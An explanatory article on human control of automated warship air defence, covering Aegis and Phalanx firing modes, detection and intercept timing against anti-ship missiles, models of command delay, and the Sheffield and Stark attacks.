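# Automated warship control and the human in the loop: reaction time, command delay and the chain of command

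## Who decides on a warship today

Automated warship control means giving a ship's computers some of the detecting, judging and firing that officers and sailors would otherwise do. Navies have argued since the first shipboard computers about whether a ship should act by itself if a missile arrives faster than its crew can act.

On American warships today the captain decides when to fire, usually through a deputy, and the computers fire on their own only when the captain has authorised it in advance. In 2021 about 90 of these ships carried Aegis, the combat system that links the radar, computers and missiles of cruisers and destroyers. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who then ran the sea-based missile defence programme, explained the rule in *Maritime Security Dialogue*, an interview series from the Washington think tank CSIS. He said the commanding officer is responsible for every weapon the ship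 fires, even when the system fires it under a rule the crew entered beforehand.

### One contact, from first alarm to firing

A warship's crew makes its combat decisions in the combat information center (CIC), the compartment where it gathers sensor reports and directs weapons. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an older course for junior officers, puts the tactical action officer (TAO) in charge there in wartime. The captain appoints each TAO in writing and usually gives them authority to release weapons, so this authority passes to another person before any computer is involved.

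A team works under the TAO. Calfee and Rowe (2004), in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, interviewed five experienced air-defence specialists and then modelled the eleven people who handle air defence on an Aegis cruiser. Some of them detect and report, others classify, and the rest carry out orders. They exchange fifteen kinds of report and six kinds of order. The cruiser in the model also directs air defence for a whole carrier group, which lengthens the chain of command. A second TAO, called the "force" TAO, makes the major decisions for all the ships and works for an air-defence commander, who reports to the commander of the group.

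*The Fire Control Problem*, a lesson in a Navy course for the sailors who run fire-control equipment, lists the steps this team follows in the detect-to-engage sequence: detection, localization, classification, tracking, weapon selection and neutralization. A companion lesson, *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, works through an imaginary attack from the TAO's point of view.

At two in the morning, about 300 nautical miles off a hostile country, an alarm goes off on a warship's electronic warfare equipment, which listens for other people's radars. The equipment compares the signal with those in its memory and draws a line on a display to show the bearing, but it has no range. The tactical action officer (TAO) tells the captain, and a radio data link carries the information to the other ships. Moments later the long-range search radar picks up a faint return, which gives the team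 a range. Meanwhile, the electronic warfare equipment identifies the signal as coming from an attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. Within minutes a second radar adds altitude, and from that the team gets an accurate course and speed.

On a real ship, someone would also be trying to find out whose aircraft it is. In the team Calfee and Rowe describe, the identification supervisor sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. If ordered, the supervisor then calls the aircraft with a query or a warning. According to the air-warfare lesson in the same U.S. Navy course, an aircraft that does not reply may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder.

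The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator manages identification, and the coordinators and TAOs use the results to label each contact. Calfee and Rowe modelled that judgement as a weighted score for course, speed, altitude, radar signal, origin and IFF reply, with thresholds taken from their experts and from naval practice. A score of 500 makes a contact "suspect" at the lowest alert level and "hostile" at the next level. The team's expectations are therefore part of the classification before anyone considers firing.

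In the imaginary attack, the aircraft nears launch range, and its radar stops searching and locks on to a single target. The TAO judges this to be hostile intent under the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when and against whom force may be used. The TAO tells the team, picks a surface-to-air missile and informs the group's anti-air warfare commander, who puts every ship on "Air Warning Red". A computer works out where the missile and target will meet. The TAO authorizes "batteries release", the missile flies at more than twice the speed of sound, and the ship's sensors confirm the kill before the pilot has launched anything.

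Much of this traffic is speech. On the ships that the Navy course describes, the air-search radar operator talks to the plotters on one telephone circuit, and the electronic warfare team has another. A third circuit joins the display consoles and can include the TAO and the weapons coordinator, who passes firing orders to the gun and missile crews "verbally or electronically". The captain has a battle circuit. Between ships, data links (Link 11 and the newer Link 16) carry the tracks in digital form. Every ship measures from one agreed point on the map, so "Red 030 100" means 30 miles west and 100 miles north of that point on every ship. Roughly speaking, positions travel as data, while people give judgements and permissions by voice, which is slower.

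The training story also describes a relatively easy case. The TAO has time to "ponder" because the target is an aircraft that the ship saw coming and that has not yet fired. If the first thing the crew sees is a missile already in flight, they must still go through the same steps, but may have no time to think about any of them.

### What happens if the person does nothing

People who debate automated weapons classify them by the human's role. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, described the three usual arrangements in a 2026 opinion piece. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator fails to act.

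If the operator freezes, a system with a human in the loop does not fire, because a person must approve the engagement. A system with a human on the loop fires anyway, because it needs no approval and the supervisor can only intervene to stop it before it fires. With the human out of the loop, there is no operator who could freeze, since the system selects and engages targets without human approval or supervision.

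If the crew is distracted, a ship that needs approval to fire may therefore take a hit it could have prevented, while one that fires unless someone vetoes it may shoot down something harmless. Both arrangements also depend on the person having time to think. A supervisor who gets half a second to object is on the loop in name only, and The Cipher Brief similarly complains that approval becomes rubber-stamping once there are more targets than anyone can review.

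Navies used the second arrangement among people long before they used it with machines. In command by negation, as they call it, a subordinate acts on their own authority and reports to a superior, who steps in only to forbid an action. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, applied the phrase to Aegis in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat*. He said operators should see what the system is doing and why, so that they can negate it, but events move too fast for them to approve each step. He also said that Aegis "theoretically could operate fully autonomously", and that the crew decides how far to let it. Calabrese's company builds Aegis, so his confidence in it should be treated with some caution, but Druggan agrees that the crew decides. They can set the system anywhere from manual operation to a mode called auto-special,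 in which it engages on its own, and can choose whether a person makes the final decision. The same ship can therefore switch from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop within a day. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons permits supervised automatic fire in time-critical defence.

### Why navies automated

The CIC dates from the Second World War, when radar began to give ships more information than a captain on the bridge could absorb. The U.S. Navy's *CIC Combat Information Center Yesterday Today* describes it as a revolution inside the ship that forced gunnery officers, navigators and captains to change how they worked. Speech was already the bottleneck, since the stations that controlled the ship and its weapons still received information mostly by voice, according to the U.S. Navy's *Radar Bulletin No. 6 (RADSIX) CIC Manual*. When action had to be instantaneous,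 the manual advised commanders to give general directives so that the CIC could issue the orders. Today, crews enter rules called doctrine statements in advance to tell the combat system what to identify or engage. This is the same solution, with a computer in place of the CIC.

Japanese suicide attacks then showed the limits of plotting by hand. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, reports that in the Philippine Sea in 1944, American carriers using the new centers intercepted every Japanese raid well before the bombers could reach their targets. It contrasts this with Okinawa a year later, where the kamikazes came in many small groups and the sailors plotting them struggled to keep up.

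The Navy's answer was the Naval Tactical Data System, an early attempt to have shipboard computers keep the plot and share it between ships. The fullest first-hand account is *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, by David Boslaugh, a retired captain who was in the project office. His history begins with the kamikazes, and a later chapter, *Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System*, dates the authorization to April 1956. Boslaugh recalls that in 1962 some officers who were about to take command of new missile ships came to the office and made the statement that gave the history its title. They said no computer would tell them what to do, let alone fire their nuclear-tipped missiles, and that they would go to sea with the system switched off. Druggan expressed the same worry some sixty years later, when he said that officers cannot blame an algorithm for a mishap.

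The anti-ship missile weakened the captains' position. In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-built Styx missiles, showing that small craft could destroy a much larger warship. Druggan describes the threat the Americans feared as large raids of missiles from Soviet ships and bombers, all reaching a carrier group at almost the same moment, and says that a string of live-fire failures in the 1960s had persuaded the US Navy that its defences would not cope. The Navy had three families of anti-aircraft missile, Talos, Terrier and Tartar. Separate teams had developed them, and Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, says that they remained largely disconnected from one another.

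Aegis grew out of that. In a January 1973 briefing, Wayne Meyer, the officer who led the work, listed five design principles: reaction time, firepower, area coverage, availability and performance in bad conditions at sea. Druggan still counts the delays in milliseconds, because a target keeps moving after the radar pulse comes back and so is never quite where the screen shows it. Aegis first went to sea on an operational ship, the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, in 1983. Its radar tracks many objects at once, one set of computers merges the reports into a single track for each object, and another works out when to fire and where the interceptor should meet its target. Watermolen, who writes for the Navy laboratory that certifies Aegis, says that this shortens the detect-to-engage sequence to seconds. This is an institution's description of its own product and gives no specific timings. Even in this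 account, operators still choose the weapon.

Ships carry a close-in weapon system to stop leakers, the missiles that get past everything else. The best-known is Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun on a mount with its own radar and fire-control computer, so it can search, track and shoot without help from the rest of the ship. Calfee and Rowe gave it a range of one nautical mile in their simulation, and at that range it can engage a missile only late in an attack. Phalanx, like Aegis, can fire with or without an order for each target.

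### What "fully automated" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different things, and evidence about one of them often gets passed off as evidence about another.

Automated warship control can mean weapons that fire by themselves, such as Phalanx and Aegis in its automatic modes. A ship that uses them may still have hundreds of people aboard. Druggan compares an Aegis ship, which has about 300 sailors, with a land-based version of Aegis in Romania, which is run by a rotation of about 33 sailors split into three watches. The other sailors on the ship look after engines, cooking, helicopters, torpedoes and the ship's other missions, so letting a computer make the firing decision would not reduce most of the crew's work.

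Automated control can also mean that a ship steers and repairs itself, which is what builders of uncrewed ships aim for. This doesn't determine who decides to fire. Such a ship could be unarmed, or it could fire only when an officer ashore approves each shot.

The most ambitious version is a central controller, a single computer system that reads all the sensors and commands weapons and ship systems directly. On the ships in the Navy course, people coordinate these functions through separate communications. Steering and engine orders have their own telephone circuit, and the CIC watch officer sends manoeuvring recommendations to the officer on the bridge. A central controller could turn the ship to give a gun a clear view, launch decoys and reroute power around damage without anyone relaying messages. A good record for Phalanx would be weak evidence that a computer could do all of this well.

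### The argument on each side

Calfee and Rowe cite the two standard examples, both involving American ships in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 two Exocet missiles hit USS Stark and nearly sank her. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner during a surface battle, after her captain had approved the shot.

The case for automatic control is that reporting and deciding take up some of the few seconds available for shooting. The National Academies' *C4ISR for Future Naval Strike Groups* (2006) argues that a faster ship therefore gets more chances at each missile. A slower ship may get none. A crew that set the limits beforehand has already used its judgement, and waiting for one more approval may only get the ship hit.

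The case for human approval is that a radar track does not show what a pilot intends. Calfee and Rowe also thought conditions at sea were so varied that full automation would be dangerous. A wrong shot can kill hundreds of people who threatened nobody, so someone with the authority to refuse it should have to make the decision and answer for it.

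## How many seconds a ship has against a missile

A crew can approve a shot only if the missile is far enough away when the ship detects it. That distance and the speeds of the missile and the ship's interceptor give a rough estimate of how many seconds the crew has.

### How far away a ship can detect a missile

Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away, so a missile that low stays below the ship's horizon for most of its flight.

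Pythagoras gives the distance. A straight line from an antenna at height h touches the sea about √(2Rh) away, where R is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by using a radius 4/3 of the real one, as RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a chapter from an electronic warfare handbook, explains. That makes R about 8,500 km, and the distance in kilometres works out at 4.12 times the square root of the height in metres. The missile's height extends the line in the same way, so the two distances add up:

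Detection range (km) = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

For an antenna 15 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√15 + √5), or about 25 km. Raising the antenna to 30 m adds less than 7 km.

A real ship may have less time. Andrews, Artelt and colleagues (2009), in *Integrated Electronic Warfare Systems aboard the United States Navy 21st Century Warship*, a Naval Postgraduate School project, call the chance of detecting a sea-skimming missile by radar at long range "unacceptably low". They think the clearest sign of an attack is the signal from the missile's own homing radar, which often switches on only near the end of the flight. In 1982 the British destroyer HMS Sheffield detected an Exocet only seconds before it hit. Humid air just above the sea can also prevent a ship's radar from detecting a missile at a range where it should, or allow it to detect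 one sooner than expected.

### From detection to intercept

Suppose a ship detects a missile at range R, and T seconds pass before its interceptor leaves. This delay covers everything in between, including tracking, identification, the decision and any relaying of orders. A missile flying at speed v covers a distance of vT in that time. The interceptor then flies out at speed u while the missile keeps coming, so they meet after (R − vT) / (u + v) seconds. Multiplying by the interceptor's speed shows how far from the ship they meet:

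Intercept range = (R − vT) × u / (u + v)

The table applies this to a missile just below the speed of sound and to one at about two and a half times that speed. The inputs are illustrative. The ship detects both missiles at the 25 km horizon, and its interceptor flies at a constant 900 m/s, although a real one has to accelerate first. The last three rows assume that the crew fires once, takes five seconds to see the result and fire again, and must make every intercept at least 2 km from the ship.

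| | Missile at 306 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 82 s | 30 s |
| First intercept after a 10 s delay | 16.5 km | 8.6 km |
| First intercept after a 25 s delay | 13.1 km | 2.0 km |
| Longest delay that allows one shot | 73 s | 25 s |
| Longest delay that allows two shots | 64 s | 11 s |
| Longest delay that allows three shots | 51 s | impossible |

An extra 15 seconds of discussion would move the first interception of the slower missile about 3 km closer to the ship, still leaving time for three shots. The same delay against the faster missile removes the second shot, and the first would intercept the missile barely far enough from the ship. A delay of about 30 seconds gives the faster missile time to reach the ship.

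The second shot matters because interceptors sometimes miss. If each has a 70 percent chance of stopping the missile, two shots stop it 91 percent of the time and three shots 97 percent. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, say a ship typically needs about a 99.5 percent chance of defeating each missile, and that with realistic weapons this usually takes three engagements. Even a computer that fired instantly would get only two well-spaced shots at the faster missile in the table. Guns, decoys or a second interceptor fired alongside the first would have to provide the remaining protection.

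Prengaman and his co-authors worked at the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped design the Ship Self-Defense System, an automated system for American carriers and amphibious ships. In their example, a missile appears over the horizon 10 nautical miles away and covers half a nautical mile per second, so the ship has 20 seconds. They estimate that a manual decision takes about 15 seconds and conclude that a human cannot be in the loop. This is slightly too strong, since the remaining five seconds would allow the interceptor in the table to meet the missile about 2.3 km out. But the ship would get only that one late shot, so their conclusion holds for any ship that needs more than one.

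### How fast the missiles are

Andrews and colleagues listed the speeds of the main anti-ship missiles in 2009. Navies still use the missiles below in 2026, although newer versions may perform differently. The figures for Russia's Zircon are based on a Russian announcement and come from an essay on the naval blog Station HYPO by Ryan Hilger, a US Navy engineering officer. The times assume that each missile flies low and that the ship detects it at 25 km.

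| Missile | Published speed | Time to cover 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| Harpoon (US), Exocet (France) | just below Mach 1 | about 82 s |
| Kalibr, also sold as Klub (Russia) | subsonic, then Mach 3 for the last 10 nautical miles | about 40 s |
| Sunburn (Russia) | Mach 2 to 3 | 25 to 37 s |
| BrahMos (India and Russia) | Mach 2.8 to 3 | 25 to 26 s |
| Zircon (Russia) | Mach 8 | about 9 s |

A missile's top speed can be a misleading guide to how long a ship has to respond. Hilger says the Kalibr crosses 20 nautical miles in 45 seconds, which assumes it sprints the whole way. If the sprint starts only 10 nautical miles from the ship, as in the Navy briefing that Andrews and colleagues cite, the same trip takes well over a minute. Andrews and colleagues also say that a Mach 3 missile detected at 10 nautical miles leaves "less than one minute", which is too generous because it would arrive in about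 18 seconds.

The Zircon figure is a worst case that may never occur, since very fast missiles usually cruise high, where the air is thin. A missile flying at 25 km rises above the ship's horizon when it is more than 650 km away, so a powerful enough radar could track it for around four minutes. The interceptor would still be much slower than its target, and each second of delay would bring the missile more than 2 km closer.

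### What early warning changes

A radar on an aircraft 3,000 m up has a horizon of about 235 km against the same missile flying at 5 m. If the aircraft is near the ship, the 850 m/s missile is more than four and a half minutes away when the radar first picks it up.

How much of this time the crew can use depends on the interceptor. If the ship can fire on the aircraft's track, it can launch the interceptor early enough to meet the missile at the ship's horizon. The interceptor takes 28 seconds to get there, so it has to leave when the missile is about 49 km away. That gives the crew more than three and a half minutes to track the missile and decide, which is long enough to talk to the captain.

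Some ships can't fire until their own radar has the target. Early warning still helps them, because an officer can approve the shot while the missile is beyond the horizon. Once the missile appears, the only delay left is the machinery's. If that delay is two seconds, the interceptor meets the fast missile about 12 km from the ship, compared with 2 km if the crew starts deliberating only when the missile appears and takes 25 seconds.

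Andrews and colleagues doubted that ships could count on this. They wrote in 2009 that networked sensors had done "remarkably little" to reveal cruise missiles before their homing radars came on, and that the arrangement needs working communications and friendly platforms nearby. An enemy can still jam a link or drive away an aircraft, so a captain should plan for the shorter time as well.

A ship may also have warning of the launching aircraft long before it has warning of a missile. In Hilger's timeline of the attack on USS Stark, another American ship relayed a track of the Iraqi aircraft more than an hour before the first Exocet hit. The pilot fired from 22.5 nautical miles, and the missile took two minutes to arrive. The crew had plenty of time to watch the aircraft, but for most of that time they had no proof that it would attack.

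### Missiles from above, drones and boats

Ballistic missiles climb high and dive, so the horizon matters much less, but the time can still be very short. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of American forces in the Middle East, described Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles in a 2024 television interview. TWZ's *Navy Has Fired Around 100 Standard Series Missiles At Houthi Drones, Missiles* quotes him as saying that they travel at about Mach 5, or 3,000 miles an hour, and that a destroyer captain has nine to 15 seconds to decide. The Palestine Chronicle, quoting the same interview, adds that about 75 seconds pass between launch and impact.

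At 3,000 miles an hour, a missile covers about 62 miles in 75 seconds. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript* gives some of these missiles a range of about 300 miles, which would take six minutes at that speed. Cooper's 75 seconds therefore applies to a fairly close launch, and a ship farther offshore would have longer. He didn't explain what happens during the other minute. Some of it presumably passes before anyone can tell where the missile is heading, and the interceptor's flight takes up more.

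The captain of USS Carney, a destroyer that fought in the Red Sea, gave a similar figure. He told reporters that the process took nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). That included working out whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and making sure that nobody was out on deck. Both officers gave reporters round numbers, but the figures agree closely enough to show that seeing a ballistic missile early doesn't guarantee a long time to decide.

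Attack drones are much slower than anti-ship missiles. A propeller-driven drone flying at an illustrative 50 m/s takes more than eight minutes to cover 25 km. At an altitude of 100 m, it comes over the horizon about 57 km away, which gives the ship 19 minutes. A ship may detect small drones late because they reflect little radar energy, but even one first detected at 5 km leaves 100 seconds, which is longer than the ship has against an Exocet detected at the horizon.

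An explosive boat at 40 knots needs about 18 minutes to reach the ship from the radar horizon. In open water, this gives the crew time to call the boat on the radio, fire a warning shot and ask for orders. But boats can mix with fishing and merchant traffic, so the crew may learn that one is hostile only when it turns towards them. If it turns 1 km away, they have about 50 seconds.

### Several missiles at once

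So far this section has treated each missile as if it were the only one. In a raid, several missiles may need to be intercepted at once, but a ship can guide only a limited number of interceptors at a time. *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (2022) treats this as a queue. Missiles arrive at some average rate, each ship can engage a fixed number at once, and each engagement takes up some of that capacity until it ends. If missiles arrive faster than the ship can engage them, the queue grows, and any missile that waits too long in it hits before the ship can engage it.

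The model assumes that arrivals are randomly spaced, but an attacker will try to make them coincide. An average rate doesn't show this clustering. Nieberg describes a day when USS Laboon, helped by fighters from a carrier, shot down 17 Houthi missiles and drones over ten hours. That averages one every 35 minutes, but the average would be the same if half of them had come in a single minute.

Delay weakens a ship's defense more when several missiles attack together. A ship might face two of the 850 m/s missiles at once and be able to guide two interceptors at a time, each with a 70 percent chance of success. After a 10-second delay, it has time for two rounds, or four shots, and stops both missiles 92 percent of the time. After 25 seconds, it has time for one round, or two shots, and the figure falls to 49 percent. These percentages match those Prengaman and colleagues calculate for four shots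 and for two.

A ship can make up for some of the delay. One that could guide four interceptors might fire two at each of two incoming missiles straight away, and would stop both 83 percent of the time even after a 25-second delay. This uses up interceptors, which Carney's captain said his ship had to ration. Decoys also help. If they have a 60 percent chance of drawing off each missile, Prengaman and colleagues' figure for two shots rises from 49 to 88 percent. A slow crew with good decoys may do nearly as well as a fast crew without them.

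Some attacks combine slow weapons with fast ones. CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the Middle East, reported that two destroyers in the Gulf of Aden defeated three ballistic missiles, three drones and a cruise missile between 30 November and 1 December. A drone alone might give the crew several minutes to respond, but if a ballistic missile appears while they are dealing with three drones, they still have only seconds to respond to it.

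### Which threats leave no time to ask

A ship has only seconds to respond to supersonic sea-skimmers first detected at the horizon, ballistic missiles launched from close by, and any missile, even a slow one, that it detects late. In early 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of USS Gravely before the ship's close-in gun shot it down, according to a CNN report in Style Magazine, *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. At just under the speed of sound, a missile covers that last mile in about five seconds. Officials told CNN that earlier intercepts were at eight miles or more.

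A subsonic missile detected at the horizon leaves a little over a minute, which is enough time for a ready crew to approve a shot if approval takes about the 15 seconds that Prengaman and colleagues assume. Drones, boats in open water and missiles that an aircraft has reported early usually leave several minutes, so people have time to approve each shot when these threats come one at a time. The argument for firing on them automatically would have to be that there are too many for the crew to handle.

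## How long a crew takes to see, report, decide and fire

Command latency is the time between information reaching a crew and the ordered action beginning. Prengaman and colleagues and USS Carney's captain give estimates between nine and 20 seconds. The crew spends part of that time thinking and part talking. When several contacts appear together, it may spend much of the time waiting for one officer to become free.

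### One order, step by step

Suppose a missile appears on the TAO's display, and the TAO orders the weapons coordinator to engage it. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The TAO sees the new track and recognises a threat | 3 |
| Choosing | The TAO picks a response | 5 |
| Speaking | The TAO gives the order | 5 |
| Repeating back | The coordinator says the order back and the TAO confirms it | 8 |
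| Interpreting | The coordinator works out which track and launcher the order means | 6 |
| Acting | The coordinator enters the command | 3 |
| **Total** | | **30** |

The times for talking are easy to check. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so an order of a dozen words takes about five seconds. Repeating it back takes another five, and the pause before the repeat and the confirmation after it might add three. The other times are guesses that assume a practised person who isn't taken by surprise.

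With a 30-second delay, the intercept formula puts the meeting point with the slower missile (306 m/s) about 12 km from the ship, but the faster missile (850 m/s) hits before the interceptor can reach it. If the coordinator skips the eight seconds spent repeating the order as a check, the delay falls to 22 seconds and the ship's only shot at the faster missile meets it 3.2 km out.

Carney's crew was expecting missiles and apparently took less than 30 seconds, so that figure is probably slow for a ready crew. It may be too fast for an unready crew, because it covers only one order passed between two people and leaves out the reports that told the tactical action officer about the missile.

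Andrews and colleagues estimated the delay for different levels of computer help. They thought an officer with no help would most often take 30 seconds, within a range of two to 36. The figure falls to 15 seconds if the computer lists every option, 10 if it narrows them to a few and eight if it suggests one. It is six seconds if the computer carries out its suggestion once the officer approves, and four if it goes ahead unless the officer objects. None of these figures was measured, and they assume that only one person acts, so they leave out the time a crew spends talking.

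Andrews and colleagues put delays like these into a simulation and advised designers to allow no more than eight seconds of human delay in a light or moderate attack, and four in a heavy one. The advice for heavy attacks has weak support. They wanted the ship to respond to a Mach 3 missile within 14 seconds, since it would arrive 16 seconds after the ship detected it at 10 miles. In their simulated heavy attacks, the average response took 11 seconds with a four-second human delay, 15 with a six-second delay and 13 with an eight-second delay. A longer delay shouldn't produce a faster response, and the team treated the six-second run as an outlier. Without that run, an eight-second delay would also meet the 14-second limit.

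In a fuller version of their model, with guns and missiles added, the ship hit about 36 targets per run whether the officer took no time or 30 seconds. Delay could not reduce the number of hits because the model gave every shot the same chance of hitting however late the ship fired it, so the result doesn't show that delay is harmless.

### Choosing among alternatives

In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick timed people as they pressed the key that matched whichever of several lamps had lit up. The more lamps there were, the longer they took, but each extra lamp added less than the one before. Psychologists now call this Hick's law. For n equally likely alternatives, a common form is:

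Reaction time = a + b × log₂(n)

Here a is the time a person needs when only one response is possible, and b is the time added whenever the number of alternatives doubles. Hick's own version used n + 1, to allow for the possibility that no lamp would light. Typical laboratory values are roughly 0.2 seconds for a and 0.15 seconds for b. With these values, a person takes 0.35 seconds to choose between two alternatives and 0.8 seconds to choose among sixteen.

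Cutting sixteen alternatives to one would therefore save 0.6 seconds. Andrews and colleagues assume that replacing a full list with a single suggestion saves seven seconds. Both figures could be right, because Hick's subjects only had to press the one correct key for each lamp, while a TAO has to read the options and consider whether the target is hostile, which weapon can reach it and what else lies in the line of fire. Hick's law supports giving a busy officer fewer choices, but most of the five seconds in the table must come from judgement.

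The law also covers signals that are not equally likely, with log₂(1/p) in place of log₂(n), where p is the chance of that signal. If the law held for signals this rare, an operator who expects a missile alarm to be real one time in a thousand would need about 1.5 seconds more than one who is sure of it. By this estimate, surprise adds little delay, provided that the operator accepts the alarm as real. The losses of the 1980s suggest that crews often lose their time before they accept it.

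### Errors that compound

Each person who passes on a message may change it. Even if each relay is correct 98 percent of the time, the chance that a message arrives intact after five relays is 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. After ten relays, it is about 82 percent.

Crews usually guard against relay errors by having the listener repeat each message back. If this catches three out of four errors, each relay becomes 99.5 percent reliable and five relays deliver 97.5 percent of messages intact. But five repeat-backs of eight seconds each take 40 seconds. A crew has that long against a drone, but the supersonic missile covers the whole distance from the horizon in less time.

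The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't change the chance that the next person makes one. On a ship, errors often have a common cause, such as a noisy circuit or a phrase that two teams understand differently. Repeating messages back helps with a noisy circuit but not with such a phrase, because the listener can repeat every word correctly and still misunderstand it.

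### Waiting for a busy officer

An officer can handle only so many contacts at once, and the rest have to wait, much as missiles wait for a ship's limited number of interceptors. The simplest model has a single server, in this case one officer. If the officer can deal with μ tracks per second and λ new tracks arrive per second, the average time from a track's arrival to the officer finishing with it is:

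Average time = 1 / (μ − λ)

An officer who needs 10 seconds per track has a μ of 0.1. If a new track comes every 20 seconds on average, λ is 0.05 and each track takes 20 seconds, half of it spent waiting. If one comes every 12.5 seconds, λ is 0.08 and the time rises to 50 seconds, even though the officer works as fast as before and is still idle a fifth of the time. The wait grows because tracks sometimes bunch together and a busier officer has fewer gaps in which to catch up. If tracks arrive every 10 seconds or less on average, the queue grows without limit.

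In the 30-second chain, the TAO spends 10 seconds choosing and speaking. If tracks arrive every 12.5 seconds, the TAO takes an average of 40 seconds to get to the missile. This raises the total delay to 70 seconds, close to the 73-second limit for firing even one shot at the slower missile.

The formula assumes that tracks arrive at random but at a steady average rate over a long period, that the officer takes them in order, and that the time per track varies widely around its average. Less variation would lower the averages, from 20 and 50 seconds to 15 and 30 if every track took exactly 10 seconds. Andrews and colleagues chose a more general model that allows any spread of handling times.

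Real officers also deal with the most dangerous track first rather than taking tracks in order, so a missile may not have to wait. But this only works if someone has already recognised it as a missile, and tracks are in the queue partly to be identified. A raid is also too short for waiting times to settle to an average. If four unidentified tracks appear together and each takes 10 seconds, the officer finishes the last one after 40 seconds, and if that is the 850 m/s missile, it will already have hit the ship.

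### HMS Sheffield, 1982

These calculations concern a crew that is trying to respond. On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Exocet missile hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield and killed 20 of her crew. Sheffield detected the missile only seconds before impact, but other British ships had picked up signs of the attack much earlier.

Spellar (2000), a British defence minister, gave Parliament a timeline of the attack on HMS Sheffield. About 13 minutes before Sheffield was hit, the carrier HMS Invincible detected a contact about 180 miles away that was consistent with the Argentine aircraft. The force had been getting many false radar contacts for several days, and officers judged this to be another. About six minutes before the hit, Sheffield's sister ship HMS Glasgow detected radar transmissions.

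Glasgow fired chaff, clouds of reflective material that give a missile a false target. According to the Royal Naval Association's *4 May*, the aircraft launched their missiles from at least 20 miles away. At just under the speed of sound, the missiles would have taken more than a minute and a half to cover that distance. Sheffield's crew didn't know about the missiles until lookouts saw the smoke trail.

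In 2006, 24 years after the attack, Nick Batho, Sheffield's anti-air warfare officer, described what happened on board. His account survives in STRASAM's *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War*, a defence website's reworked version, so it depends on both his memory and another writer's rewording. Batho says that, according to intelligence reports he had received, Argentina had Exocets but had not yet integrated them with its Super Étendard aircraft. He expected ordinary bombs, which the pilots could aim only if they could see the ship, so cloud height seemed to matter most. He left the operations room, the British equivalent of the CIC, to check the clouds himself. On the way back he stopped at his cabin to look up Argentine bombing equipment, then talked to some of the crew for a few minutes.

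A loudspeaker call brought Batho back. The principal warfare officer told him that another ship had reported the Super Étendard's radar. Batho had heard such reports for days, and every one had turned out to be a friendly Sea Harrier. He asked whether British fighters were on that bearing and was told no. The missile director was trying to lock on to a target but could not. Batho did not fire chaff, he says, because the ship had 48 chaff rockets, enough for three patterns, and because he still believed the threat was bombs.

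The official inquiry was harsher, finding that the principal warfare officer failed to react to Glasgow's detection "partly through inexperience, but more importantly from inadequacy", as quoted in the UK Defence Journal's *Peace and the Royal Navy*. Officers on the bridge were "mesmerised" by the sight of the missiles and broadcast no warning. Nobody called the captain, and the ship neither went to action stations nor fired chaff. The fleet commander's minute forwarding the Ministry of Defence's *Board of Inquiry* report remained classified until 2017. Batho rejects any suggestion that others on board were negligent. He admits a "serious error of judgement" in leaving the operations room, but says nobody can be certain that staying would have changed the outcome.

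Relaying the warning was a small part of the problem. Glasgow's report reached Sheffield's operations room, and a 30-second chain of command would have left more than five of the six minutes. The officers lost that time because they didn't believe the report, after false alarms and mistaken intelligence had given them reasons to doubt it. An automatic system would have decided faster, but it would have made the same mistake if it ignored the Super Étendard because of the same intelligence. Sheffield also had trouble detecting the attack herself. Her satellite communications set was transmitting just beforehand, and Batho says this jammed the frequency band of the aircraft's radar.

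### USS Stark, 1987

The crew of the American frigate USS Stark had been tracking an Iraqi aircraft in the Persian Gulf for more than an hour when the aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the ship. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States. The table combines Hilger's timeline on Station HYPO with the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. The right-hand column is an interpretation of what delayed the crew.

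| Time | What happened | Cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20:55 | The captain asks why the aircraft isn't on Stark's radar. The operator changes the range scale and finds it 70 nautical miles away. | Failure to notice |
| 21:02 | The aircraft's radar locks on to Stark. The radar operator asks to send a warning, and the TAO answers, "No, wait." | Probably disbelief |
| 21:05 | The aircraft turns towards Stark at 32.5 nautical miles. The CIC team misses the turn. | Failure to notice |
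| 21:07 | The pilot fires the first Exocet. A lookout mistakes the launch for a distant surface contact. The TAO now sees the turn and someone calls the captain, but nobody can find him. | Failure to notice, unreadiness |
| 21:08 | Stark sends radio warnings while the pilot fires again. An operator hears the aircraft's radar lock on for seven to ten seconds. The TAO allows the crew to arm the chaff launchers, and they put Phalanx, the close-in gun, on standby. | Unreadiness |
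| 21:09 | A lookout reports an inbound missile, but nobody passes the report to the TAO. The first Exocet hits. | Failed relay |
| 21:09:30 | The second Exocet hits and explodes. | |

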